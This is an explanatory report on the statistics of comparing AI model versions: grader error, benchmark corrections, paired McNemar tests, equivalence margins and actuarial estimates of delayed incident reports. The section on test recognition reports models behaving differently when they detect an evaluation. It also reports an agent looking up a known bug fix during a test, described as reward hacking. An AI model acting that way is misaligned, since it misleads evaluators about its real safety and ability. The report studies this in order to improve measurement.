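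Suppose that version A truly complies with 6% of requests, and that the old grader catches 90% of compliant answers and wrongly flags 1% of refusals. The measured rate is 6.3%. A new grader catches 95% of compliant answers but wrongly flags 4% of refusals, which raises the measured rate to 9.5%. This looks like the difference between versions A and B, but the model's answers haven't changed. Nearly all of the increase comes from wrongly flagged refusals. These errors distort the measured rate most when a model refuses almost everything.

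A mistake in the statistical analysis can have the same effect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, estimates each model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. It fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's analysis had included a term that penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). For the strongest models, this moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. When METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less.

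The correction did not change the models or their test runs. But suppose it lowered one model's published horizon from ten hours to eight, and the model's successor had a corrected horizon of ten hours. Someone who compared the successor's figure with the older model's uncorrected one would see no progress, although the horizon had grown by a quarter.

Adding tasks hadn't exposed the mistake. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was narrower, but the penalty stayed in the analysis until March.

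METR also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success reduced it to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. Most of the alternatives stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The intervals are this wide mainly because there are so few long tasks. METR calculates them by resampling the tasks and attempts, so they don't account for the choice of curve or for errors in the estimated task lengths.

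The questions can also be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected set followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338.

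Such errors lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Suppose 30% of a test's answer keys are wrong and every correct solution to those problems is marked as a failure. A model that can solve 60% of the problems will score 42%, and one that can solve 30% will score 21%. Correcting the keys adds 18 points to the first model's score and 9 to the second's. Scores on FrontierMath rose across the board after its errors were fixed, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Epoch rescored a selection of existing models on the corrected set, so readers can compare new models' scores with these instead of the old ones.

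### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In mid-2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite" (not prime). A test of only composite numbers would have shown an equally large improvement.

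Chen and colleagues revised the paper and used 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Much of the apparent contradiction with the reply probably arises because the two sides chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, to remove shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version could recognise.

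The revised results also show that most of the decline came from the June version ignoring an instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version fewer than four. Without that instruction the scores were much closer, at 59.6% for March and 51.0% for June. On another task, counting numbers with a special property, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June version ignored the instruction, but they doubted that the March version's steps were real reasoning, because it often listed the possible divisors without trying them.

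The results on programming depended even more on scoring. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent each whole answer to an automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. But the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the answers impossible to run. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. The grader was the same for both versions, but the change in formatting made an 18-point rise look like a 42-point fall.

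As Narayanan and Kapoor argued, the study didn't show a loss of ability. It did show the change in behaviour that Chen and colleagues reported, which would have mattered to a business whose software relied on plain code. The study's result on sensitive questions was less open to objections about scoring, because people had labelled every answer by hand. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 such questions in March and 5 in June.

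### When a model recognises the test

Some recent models can tell when someone is testing them and behave differently, as the *Singapore Consensus* notes. This can produce a shift even if the developer changes nothing in the test, because a new version may recognise it more often than the old one:

measured rate = share recognised × rate when recognised + (1 − share recognised) × rate when not recognised

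Suppose that two versions of a model both comply with 9% of the misuse requests they take to be real, but only 3% of those they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 20% of the requests in an evaluation as tests and the new version recognises 70%, the measured compliance rate falls from 7.8% to 4.8%. The new version looks safer, but both versions would comply with 9% of misuse requests from real users.

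Recognising a test can also raise a model's ability score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a case from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An agent had to repair a bug from 2019 but couldn't reproduce it, because the test computer contained a newer version of the program. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the published solution. Cursor responded by restricting internet access and hiding the project's history. But Jain warns that models may change their behaviour in subtler ways when they recognise a test, and such restrictions wouldn't prevent that.

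### Running the old model on the new setup

If the setup has changed, the most direct remedy is to test the old model again on the new one. Suppose that the old model scored 40% on the old setup and the new model scored 46% on the new setup. The developer reruns the old model on the new setup and gets 45%. The six-point difference then splits into two parts:

setup: 45% − 40% = 5 points

model: 46% − 45% = 1 point

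An estimated five of the six points come from the setup, though all three scores are noisy. If each score came from 400 questions and the developer treated the results as independent, the 95% interval for the remaining one-point difference would run from about −6 to +8. The rerun has corrected the false impression of a six-point improvement, but it hasn't shown that the new model is better than the old one.

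The old model may no longer be available. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their reply that in 2023 OpenAI kept dated versions for only a few months. A developer can store its own old models, but an outside tester can't rerun one that the developer has withdrawn. The tester could instead run a third model on both setups and assume that the shift is the same for all models. That assumption is risky, since the shift for GPT-6 Astra varied greatly even between settings of that one model.

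Reruns can also be slow and expensive. Astra's score of 62.7% cost about $26,000 to produce. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If only the grader or the formula has changed, though, the developer can rescore stored answers without running the model again.

The rerun can also give a misleading answer if the new setup helps only the newer model. Cursor tested two Anthropic models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, with its standard setup and with the restricted one. Jain's results were:

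| Model | Restricted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 91.2% |

A developer that tested Opus 4.6 on the restricted setup and later tested Opus 4.8 on the standard one would see a 15.1-point increase. Rerunning Opus 4.6 on the standard setup changes its score by only 0.2 points, so by this method nearly the whole increase counts as a change in the model. But when both models are tested on the restricted setup, Opus 4.8 leads by 5.9 points. The other 9 or so points come from the standard setup's open access to the internet and the project's history, where Opus 4.8 can look up known fixes. Opus 4.6 hardly benefits from that access.

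The developer can't detect this by rerunning the old model alone. They also have to run the new model on the old setup, which is possible only if someone has kept that setup working. If the measured improvement differs between the two setups, the developer has to decide which setup is closer to the conditions in which the model could do harm.

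## Testing whether two versions of a model differ

Suppose the developer has run versions A and B on the same setup, so the gap between 24 and 36 compliant answers can't come from a change in the test. It could still come from noise. The simplest check treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of 400 requests. The two variances then add up:

standard error of the difference = √(1.19² + 1.43²) ≈ 1.86 points

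Dividing the 3-point rise by this standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. z is about 1.6, and the two-sided p-value, which counts both rises and falls at least this large, is about 0.11. The 95% interval for the rise runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. By the usual convention, the difference between A and B isn't significant.

But A and B answered the same 400 requests, and this calculation throws that information away.

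### Comparing the versions request by request

The developer can sort the requests by what each version did:

| | B refused | B complied |
|---|---|---|
| A refused | 358 | 18 |
| A complied | 6 | 18 |

The versions behaved differently on 24 requests, called flips. B complied with 18 that A had refused, and A complied with 6 that B refused. In 1947 the statistician McNemar pointed out that only the flips matter for deciding whether two such rates differ. If both versions have the same underlying compliance rate, a flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is therefore the chance of getting 18 or more heads in 24 tosses:

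p = (number of sequences with 18 or more heads) / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.011

This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which tests only for a rise in compliance. The two-sided p-value is twice as large, about 0.023. A developer who cares only about deterioration can use the one-sided version, but has to choose it before seeing the results. Someone who chooses the direction after seeing which way the score moved will have twice the stated rate of false alarms.

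The interval for the rise also gets narrower. Each request adds +1, −1 or 0 to the difference between the versions, so

standard error = √((share of flips − rise²) / n) = √((0.06 − 0.03²) / 400) ≈ 0.012

and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. The same answers that looked inconclusive now give fairly good evidence of a rise, though it could be anything from trivial to nearly a doubling.

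Pairing helps because some requests are harder to refuse than others. A sample that happens to include many hard requests raises both versions' scores, and the shared part of that increase cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing wherever two models have answered the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired method typically needed about 2.15 times as many questions to detect the same gap.

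The test excludes the 376 requests on which A and B agree, because they add nothing to the difference. If the developer added 1,000 easy requests that both versions refuse, the measured rise would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.9. The p-value would still be 0.011, so the evidence of a change would be just as strong.

Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. With 24 flips, a split of 18 to 6 is just enough for significance at the two-sided 5% level, because a split of 17 to 7 gives p = 0.064. No split gives a p-value of exactly 5%, so the test's real false-alarm rate here is 2.3%. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider the exact test too conservative and favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For A and B, it gives a two-sided p of 0.015.

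The choice between the exact test and the usual approximation rarely matters except in borderline cases. One of Kotawala's pairs differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with p = 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. The small gap between those p-values should not change anyone's decision about a model.

### Flips that come in groups

The coin-toss argument requires the flips to be independent, and they aren't if the 400 requests include rewordings of the same originals. If ten of the 18 requests on which B got worse are versions of one original, they are closer to one change than to ten. Counting them as one leaves 9 flips against 6, and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.011 to about 0.30.

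The design effect applies to differences between versions as well as to single scores, so even mild grouping can widen the 95% interval for the rise enough to include zero. A design effect of 1.6 is enough, and groups of ten reach it when the differences within a group have a correlation of only about 0.07. Miller's clustered standard errors correct for the grouping if the developer calculates them from each request's difference between A and B instead of from one version's scores.

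Grouping questions changed several of Kotawala's conclusions. He calls a gap resolved if the test has enough questions to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which amounts to a z of at least 2.8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps among the nine between neighbouring models in the top ten rose from four to six when he grouped the questions by subject instead of treating them as independent. The rise from A to B would be unresolved even without grouping, since its z is about 2.5.

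Counting repeated runs separately can inflate the number of flips. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each. They couldn't distinguish the refusals of Claude Opus 4.5 from those of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, and no prompt changed in the other direction. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, all 23 would go in the same direction about once in four million tries. Counting individual answers gives 112 flips instead of 23, but most are repeats of the same prompts and add little evidence. The prompts also come in groups of three, and those within a group differ mainly in the protein, so even 23 may overstate the number of independent changes.

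The change in Opus 4.7 is still hard to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't show that the model became safer. Weidener and colleagues found that the model was no better than earlier versions at detecting prompts with potential for misuse, and much worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones.

### Random flips and real deterioration

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon ran the most thorough test of McNemar's method on language models in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (2026). To find out whether cheaper ways of running a model make it less accurate, they compared 17 variants of four openly available models with the originals on up to six benchmarks, which together contain 25,282 questions.

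Four of the variants should in theory have behaved exactly like the original: a plain rerun, different serving software, one chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip. Rounding errors still flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts. The flips were about equally common in both directions, and the method correctly flagged none of the four variants.

Most of the other variants store numbers with less precision to save memory and time. The table shows some of the results. A positive drop means the variant was less accurate.

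| Variant | Flips | Drop in accuracy | p, pooled | p, max drop | p, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, plain rerun | 1.3% | −0.02 points | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B model, 8-bit weights and calculations | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B model, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 8B model, 8-bit weights only | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 70B model, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

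The second and third rows have nearly the same share of flips, but only the variant in the third row got worse. The count of flips measures how much a model's behaviour changed, but finding out whether it got worse requires comparing the number of flips in each direction.

The three p-values come from different ways of combining benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. It works best when a model gets slightly worse at everything, and a large benchmark with no change can drown out a small one with a real decline.
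- The max drop test takes the benchmark with the largest decline relative to its noise. It then simulates how large the worst decline would be if every flip were a coin toss.
- Fisher's method calculates a separate p-value for each benchmark and combines them by adding their logarithms. It usually falls between the other two in its ability to detect either kind of decline.

For the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the pooled test detected no decline but the other two tests did, which suggests that the decline was concentrated in one part of the evaluation. The same pattern should concern a developer who tests separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-harm, because combining the results can hide a rise in one category.

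Kübler and colleagues go a little far in concluding that even a drop of 0.3 points can be "confidently attributed" to real deterioration. They flag a variant if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, which could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. A strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the smallest one for the 0.29-point drop is 0.025. The drop is probably real, since the same change clearly harmed the smaller model, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the 0.79-point drop.

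The Amazon experiments measured accuracy, not safety, and a variant that keeps its accuracy could still refuse fewer harmful requests. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines whether another way to save computing power makes models less safe, applied the exact McNemar test to 472 harmful requests. It also reran unchanged models with the requests in a different order, and the share of harmful answers from the same model changed by as much as 2.75 percentage points, or 13 requests. A developer with a fixed rule such as "investigate any rise above 2 points" could therefore investigate a model that had not changed. McNemar's test allows for such changes as long as random flips are equally likely in both directions.

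The Amazon paper suggests removing questions that are unlikely to flip, which could be dangerous in safety tests. Kübler and colleagues reason that questions on which the two versions agree add cost but no evidence. They ran the original 8B model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found that the results for 5,604 never changed. Removing those cut the test almost in half, and the remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two degraded variants. In a test of misuse, however, the requests that the old version always refuses include the ones where a failure would be most alarming. If those were removed, the test would no longer check whether the new version has started to comply with them.

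### How many requests it takes to detect a change

The number of requests needed depends on the size of the rise, on the share of flips, and on how often the developer is willing to be wrong:

requests needed = (z for false alarms + z for power)² × share of flips / rise²

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.84. If 6% of requests flip, detecting a 3-point rise takes

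(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.03² ≈ 410 requests

and detecting a 1-point rise takes about 3,700. A two-sided test would need about 520 and 4,700. The test of 400 requests was therefore about the right size for a 3-point rise, but it would have detected a 1-point rise only about 20% of the time. For a model that complies with 6% of harmful requests, a 1-point rise means one sixth more harmful answers.

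More flips make a rise harder to detect, because the same rise is a smaller imbalance among more random changes. If 12% of requests flip and the rise is still 3 points, the developer needs about 820 requests. The developer can't know the share of flips before running the test, but can estimate it from the individual answers of earlier versions if those were kept.

Testers can also reduce the effect of random flips by running each request several times and comparing the averages. Miller's version of the formula divides each model's within-question variance by its number of runs. In his 198-question example, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

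Kotawala warns of a mistake that makes a test appear to need about half as many questions as it does. Many standard calculators assume two independent samples and correctly return the size of each one. Multiplying that size by one minus the correlation between the models' scores, to account for pairing, leaves out the second model's noise. In his example, this gives 515 questions when the right answer is 1,028.

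### Showing that a model has not become worse

Suppose that version C also complies with 24 of the 400 requests, with 12 flips in each direction. The two-sided McNemar test gives p = 1, but a developer could not conclude from this that the risk is unchanged, because the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to 2.0 points. If C were worse by 1.5 points, it would give a quarter more harmful answers, and the test would still often find no significant difference.

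Since a small test detects very little, developers who treated "not significant" as "safe" could pass most easily by using fewer requests.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on showing that the two versions are similar. The developer first states a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the versions differ by at least that much. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against a fall as large. With a 5% error rate for each test, a model passes if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Version C passes with a margin of 3 points and very narrowly fails with a margin of 2.

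For safety, the developer can usually ignore the lower end, because it isn't a problem if the new version complies with fewer harmful requests. A non-inferiority test checks only that the rise in compliance is below the margin. Its null hypothesis, which *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) states for prediction models in general, is that the new model is unacceptably worse than the old one. Under this null hypothesis, the model fails if there is too little data, so the developer has a reason to run a larger test.

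The formula for detecting a change also gives the number of requests a non-inferiority test needs, with the margin in place of the rise. If the versions are truly equal and 6% of requests flip, the test needs about 410 requests for a margin of 3 points and 3,700 for a margin of 1 point. An equivalence test needs about 40% more because both ends of the confidence interval must fall within the margin. Both tests need more requests if the new version is slightly worse.

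Developers who claim that two models are equivalent rarely do any of this. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 public claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance or came with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need for a paired test. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals from public records. The two scores were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

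Most of the comparisons were too small to show either a difference or equivalence. For older compression methods, 4.9% of comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and the other 69% showed neither. Newer methods changed the models less, but 78% of those comparisons were still inconclusive.

Singh also calculated how many questions such claims need. In one case, two compression methods differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, with flips on 17.7% of them. He estimated that a 2-point margin would require 2,730 problems, which is too low because his formula uses the z value for a one-sided test. At his sample sizes, an equivalence test would have only about 60% power instead of 80%. The correct number is about 3,800, which strengthens his criticism of the published claims.

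With enough data, a difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how scaffolds affect models' results on safety benchmarks, with a margin of 2 points. Overall, the effect of one scaffold, ReAct, was significant (p = 0.017 after correction for several tests) and also passed the equivalence test. When the four benchmarks were tested separately, ReAct passed on three and failed on the one about refusing harmless requests.

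Whether two versions count as equivalent depends on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but it would also make version B equivalent to version A, even though B gave 50% more harmful answers. For a model that complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, even a 2-point margin would allow the rate to quadruple.

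Evaluators can avoid an argument about the margin by reporting the smallest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For a non-inferiority test, this is the estimated rise plus 1.645 standard errors. Version C would pass with any margin above 2.0 points, and version B with any margin above 5.0. Readers can compare these figures with the largest rise they would accept.

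### A biology trial with no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Its main result was not statistically significant. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block such requests.

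The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group could therefore have been anywhere from about a quarter as likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

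Pairing couldn't help here because each person was in only one group. The larger problem was that so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers then used a Bayesian model to combine the results of all five. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers added it after seeing the results, and it measures the effect on single tasks rather than on the whole sequence.

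Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" the completion of complex laboratory procedures. Whether the data support this depends on what counts as substantial. The trial gives fairly good evidence against a threefold increase, but it can't rule out a 1.5-fold increase, which is close to its estimate of 1.42. The trial also provides little evidence about current models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

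### Many indicators at once

Developers rarely track only one indicator. If a developer tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real indicators are usually somewhat correlated, because a version that complies more often with one kind of harmful request probably does so with others. The chance is therefore lower than 64%, but normally still well above 5%.

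The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 indicators needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to be flagged. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, flagging indicators until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.0025, and flags that indicator and all those before it.

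In an invented example, the seven smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Method | Indicators flagged | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7 | False alarms per indicator |
| Bonferroni | 1 | Chance of any false alarm |
| Holm | 1 | Chance of any false alarm |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | Expected share of alarms that are false |

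*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found a similar pattern when it planted known effects in data for audits of language models. Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of the effects it flagged were false positives.

Intervals also need a correction if readers will look through 20 of them for the worst result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods in simulations and recommends the Šidák correction for tests with fewer than 100 items. For 20 indicators, the correction replaces each 95% interval with a roughly 99.74% interval. As an illustration, applying it to versions A and B would widen the interval for the rise from 0.6–5.4 points to about −0.7 to 6.7 points.

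The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes the test miss more real changes. With 400 requests per indicator, 6% flips and a true 3-point rise, the one-sided test has about 79% power without the correction and 36% with it. The developer would need nearly 900 requests per indicator to reach 80% power with the correction. Version B's p-value of 0.011 would no longer be significant if the misuse test were one of 20. For severe harms, missing a real rise nearly two times out of three seems too much to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms, though that depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

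The developer can reduce this problem by naming a few main indicators in advance and correcting only for those. The biology trial shows why they have to be named in advance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet group (p = 0.025). This was one of eight comparisons, because the researchers tested four tasks, each with all participants and again with only the regular ones. One p-value below 0.05 among eight isn't surprising, although this one would look like a clear effect if reported alone. The result is weak evidence by itself, but a good reason to run another trial on that task.

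A second test is often a better safeguard against false alarms than a strict correction. The developer can test all 20 indicators at the 5% level and then retest the flagged ones using new requests. The probability of a false alarm in both tests is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 per indicator, the same as with Bonferroni. A real 3-point rise would be flagged by both tests about 62% of the time, compared with 36% for the single strict test. If nothing has changed, about one indicator in 20 will need the extra 400 requests.

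## Delayed reports: estimating incidents that are not yet known

After a model's release, an incident is missing from the developer's count until someone notices it, reports it and confirms it. A developer that doubts a test result can run 400 new requests, but it can't rerun last month's incidents and has to wait for the missing ones to be confirmed.

This delay makes recent months look safer than they were. The September count, for example, grew from 12 to 20 by Christmas. Waiting doesn't fix this, because the latest month is always missing most of its reports. A chart of monthly incidents will therefore fall at its right-hand end every time someone draws it, even if the rate of incidents hasn't changed.

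Public databases add further delays. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies mostly on news stories, so an incident has to reach the press, a volunteer has to submit it, and an editor has to approve it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that most full reports waiting for that last stage were one to two weeks old. Reports can take days, weeks or even months to enter such databases, according to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026). Legal deadlines shorten the wait but don't remove it. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident.

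### The chain-ladder method

Insurers have the same problem. *Loss Reserving*, a textbook chapter by Antonio, Beirlant and Verdonck, explains that an insurer collects premiums before it knows what the policies will cost, so it has to set aside a reserve for accidents that have already happened. Some of these accidents have led to claims that the insurer hasn't finished paying. Others are "incurred but not reported" (IBNR), meaning the insurer doesn't know about them yet. Similarly, an AI developer can list the incidents that are awaiting confirmation, but it has to estimate the ones nobody has reported.

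Actuaries arrange the data in a run-off triangle, with one row for each period in which accidents happened and one column for each age of the data. This invented triangle shows a developer's confirmed incidents at the end of April:

| Month of incident | By the end of that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 18 | 22 | |
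| March | 11 | 17 | | |
| April | 14 | | | |

The latest figures for January to April are 20, 22, 17 and 14. January's reports have had three more months to arrive than April's, so the apparent fall of more than a third since February may be due to reports that have not arrived yet.

The chain-ladder method fills in the empty cells. *Loss Reserving* calls it the most widely used way to estimate reserves, and insurers were already relying on it by the early 1970s. It assumes that every month's count grows with age in roughly the same proportions. The ratio by which a count typically grows from one age to the next is the development factor:

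first month to second: (16 + 18 + 17) / (10 + 12 + 11) = 51 / 33 ≈ 1.545

second to third: (19 + 22) / (16 + 18) = 41 / 34 ≈ 1.206

third to fourth: 20 / 19 ≈ 1.053

Each factor uses only months that have counts at both ages. Adding up the counts before dividing gives more weight to months with more incidents. The last factor is based on a single late report from January, so it is little more than a guess.

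Multiplying a month's latest count by the factors it has yet to go through gives its ultimate count, the number of incidents that the developer will know of once all reports have arrived:

February: 22 × 1.053 ≈ 23.2

March: 17 × 1.206 × 1.053 ≈ 21.6

April: 14 × 1.545 × 1.206 × 1.053 ≈ 27.5

January's estimate stays at 20 if no reports arrive after three months. The estimates for the four months are now 20, 23.2, 21.6 and 27.5, so incidents appear to be rising, whereas before they appeared to be falling.

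April's three factors multiply to 1.96, so the developer typically knows of 51% of a month's incidents when the month ends, 79% one month later and 95% two months later. Insurance data can take longer to complete. In the example in *Loss Reserving*, which covers ten years of accidents, payments grow by 49% in the first year after the accident year and by 8% in the second, and small amounts still arrive in the ninth.

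### Whether April was really worse

The estimate of 27.5 comes from multiplying the 14 reports received by almost 2, which also almost doubles any chance variation in that count. It is safer to test for a rise using the reports that have arrived than using the estimate.

The average ultimate count for January to March is 21.6. If April was a similar month, the developer should know of 21.6 / 1.96 ≈ 11 of its incidents by now. Counts of independent events usually follow a Poisson distribution. With an expected count of 11, about 22% of months would have 14 or more known incidents by this point, as April does, so the developer hasn't shown that the risk has changed.

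The 22% is calculated as if the expected count of 11 were exact, but 11 is the average of only three months in the first column (10, 12 and 11). The test therefore compares all four months at the same age. To allow for noise in the baseline as well, the developer can take the 47 incidents in that column and calculate the probability that 14 or more would fall in April if each were equally likely to fall in any of the four months. This probability is about 27%.

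Either figure would be higher still if incidents came in clusters, for example because many people copied the same jailbreak from a website.

This result shouldn't reassure a developer either. April would have needed at least 18 reports for the increase to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Incidents are so few that even if their true rate had risen by half, there would be only a 39% chance of seeing that many reports by the end of the month.

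### Combining the reports with a prior estimate

The chain-ladder estimate for the newest month depends entirely on the first few reports. One more report in April would raise the estimated final count by almost two incidents. If no reports had arrived in April, the estimate would be zero, which is implausible.

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, another standard tool of actuaries, avoids this by starting from a prior estimate, made before the month began. It uses the prior only for the incidents that haven't been reported yet:

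ultimate count = reports so far + prior × share not yet reported

If the developer had expected 21 incidents in April, this gives 14 + 21 × 0.49 ≈ 24.3. One more report would now add only one incident to the estimate, and the estimate for a month without reports would still be about 10.

Bornhuetter–Ferguson is more accurate than chain-ladder when the month is recent, the counts are small and the prior is roughly right. For April, assume that the prior is 21 incidents, the counts are Poisson and the development factors are correct. If the true expected number of incidents is also 21, the typical error is about 4.5 incidents for chain-ladder and about 3.2 for Bornhuetter–Ferguson. Bornhuetter–Ferguson is more accurate only if the true expected number is between about 15.5 and 28.5. For older months the choice of method makes little difference. February's estimate is 23.2 with chain-ladder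 and 23.1 with Bornhuetter–Ferguson, using the same prior.

Despite this accuracy, Bornhuetter–Ferguson understates changes in risk. Its prior is based on past months, so about half of April's estimate rests on the assumption that nothing has changed. If the true number of incidents had doubled from 21 to 42, the estimate at the end of April would average about 32, showing only half of the increase. The method is therefore a poor way to decide whether risk has risen, although it is a good way to forecast how many incidents staff will have to handle.

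### How wrong the estimate could be

For a long time, chain-ladder produced an estimate without any measure of its error. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, supplied a formula that needs only the triangle itself:

squared error = (ultimate count)² × sum over the remaining steps of (σ² / f²) × (1 / C + 1 / S)

Here f is the development factor for a step, and σ² measures how much the individual months' growth varied around it. C is the month's count at the start of the step, estimated if necessary, and S is the sum of the earlier months' counts at the same age. The 1 / C term accounts for random variation in the reports still to come, and the 1 / S term accounts for error in estimating f.

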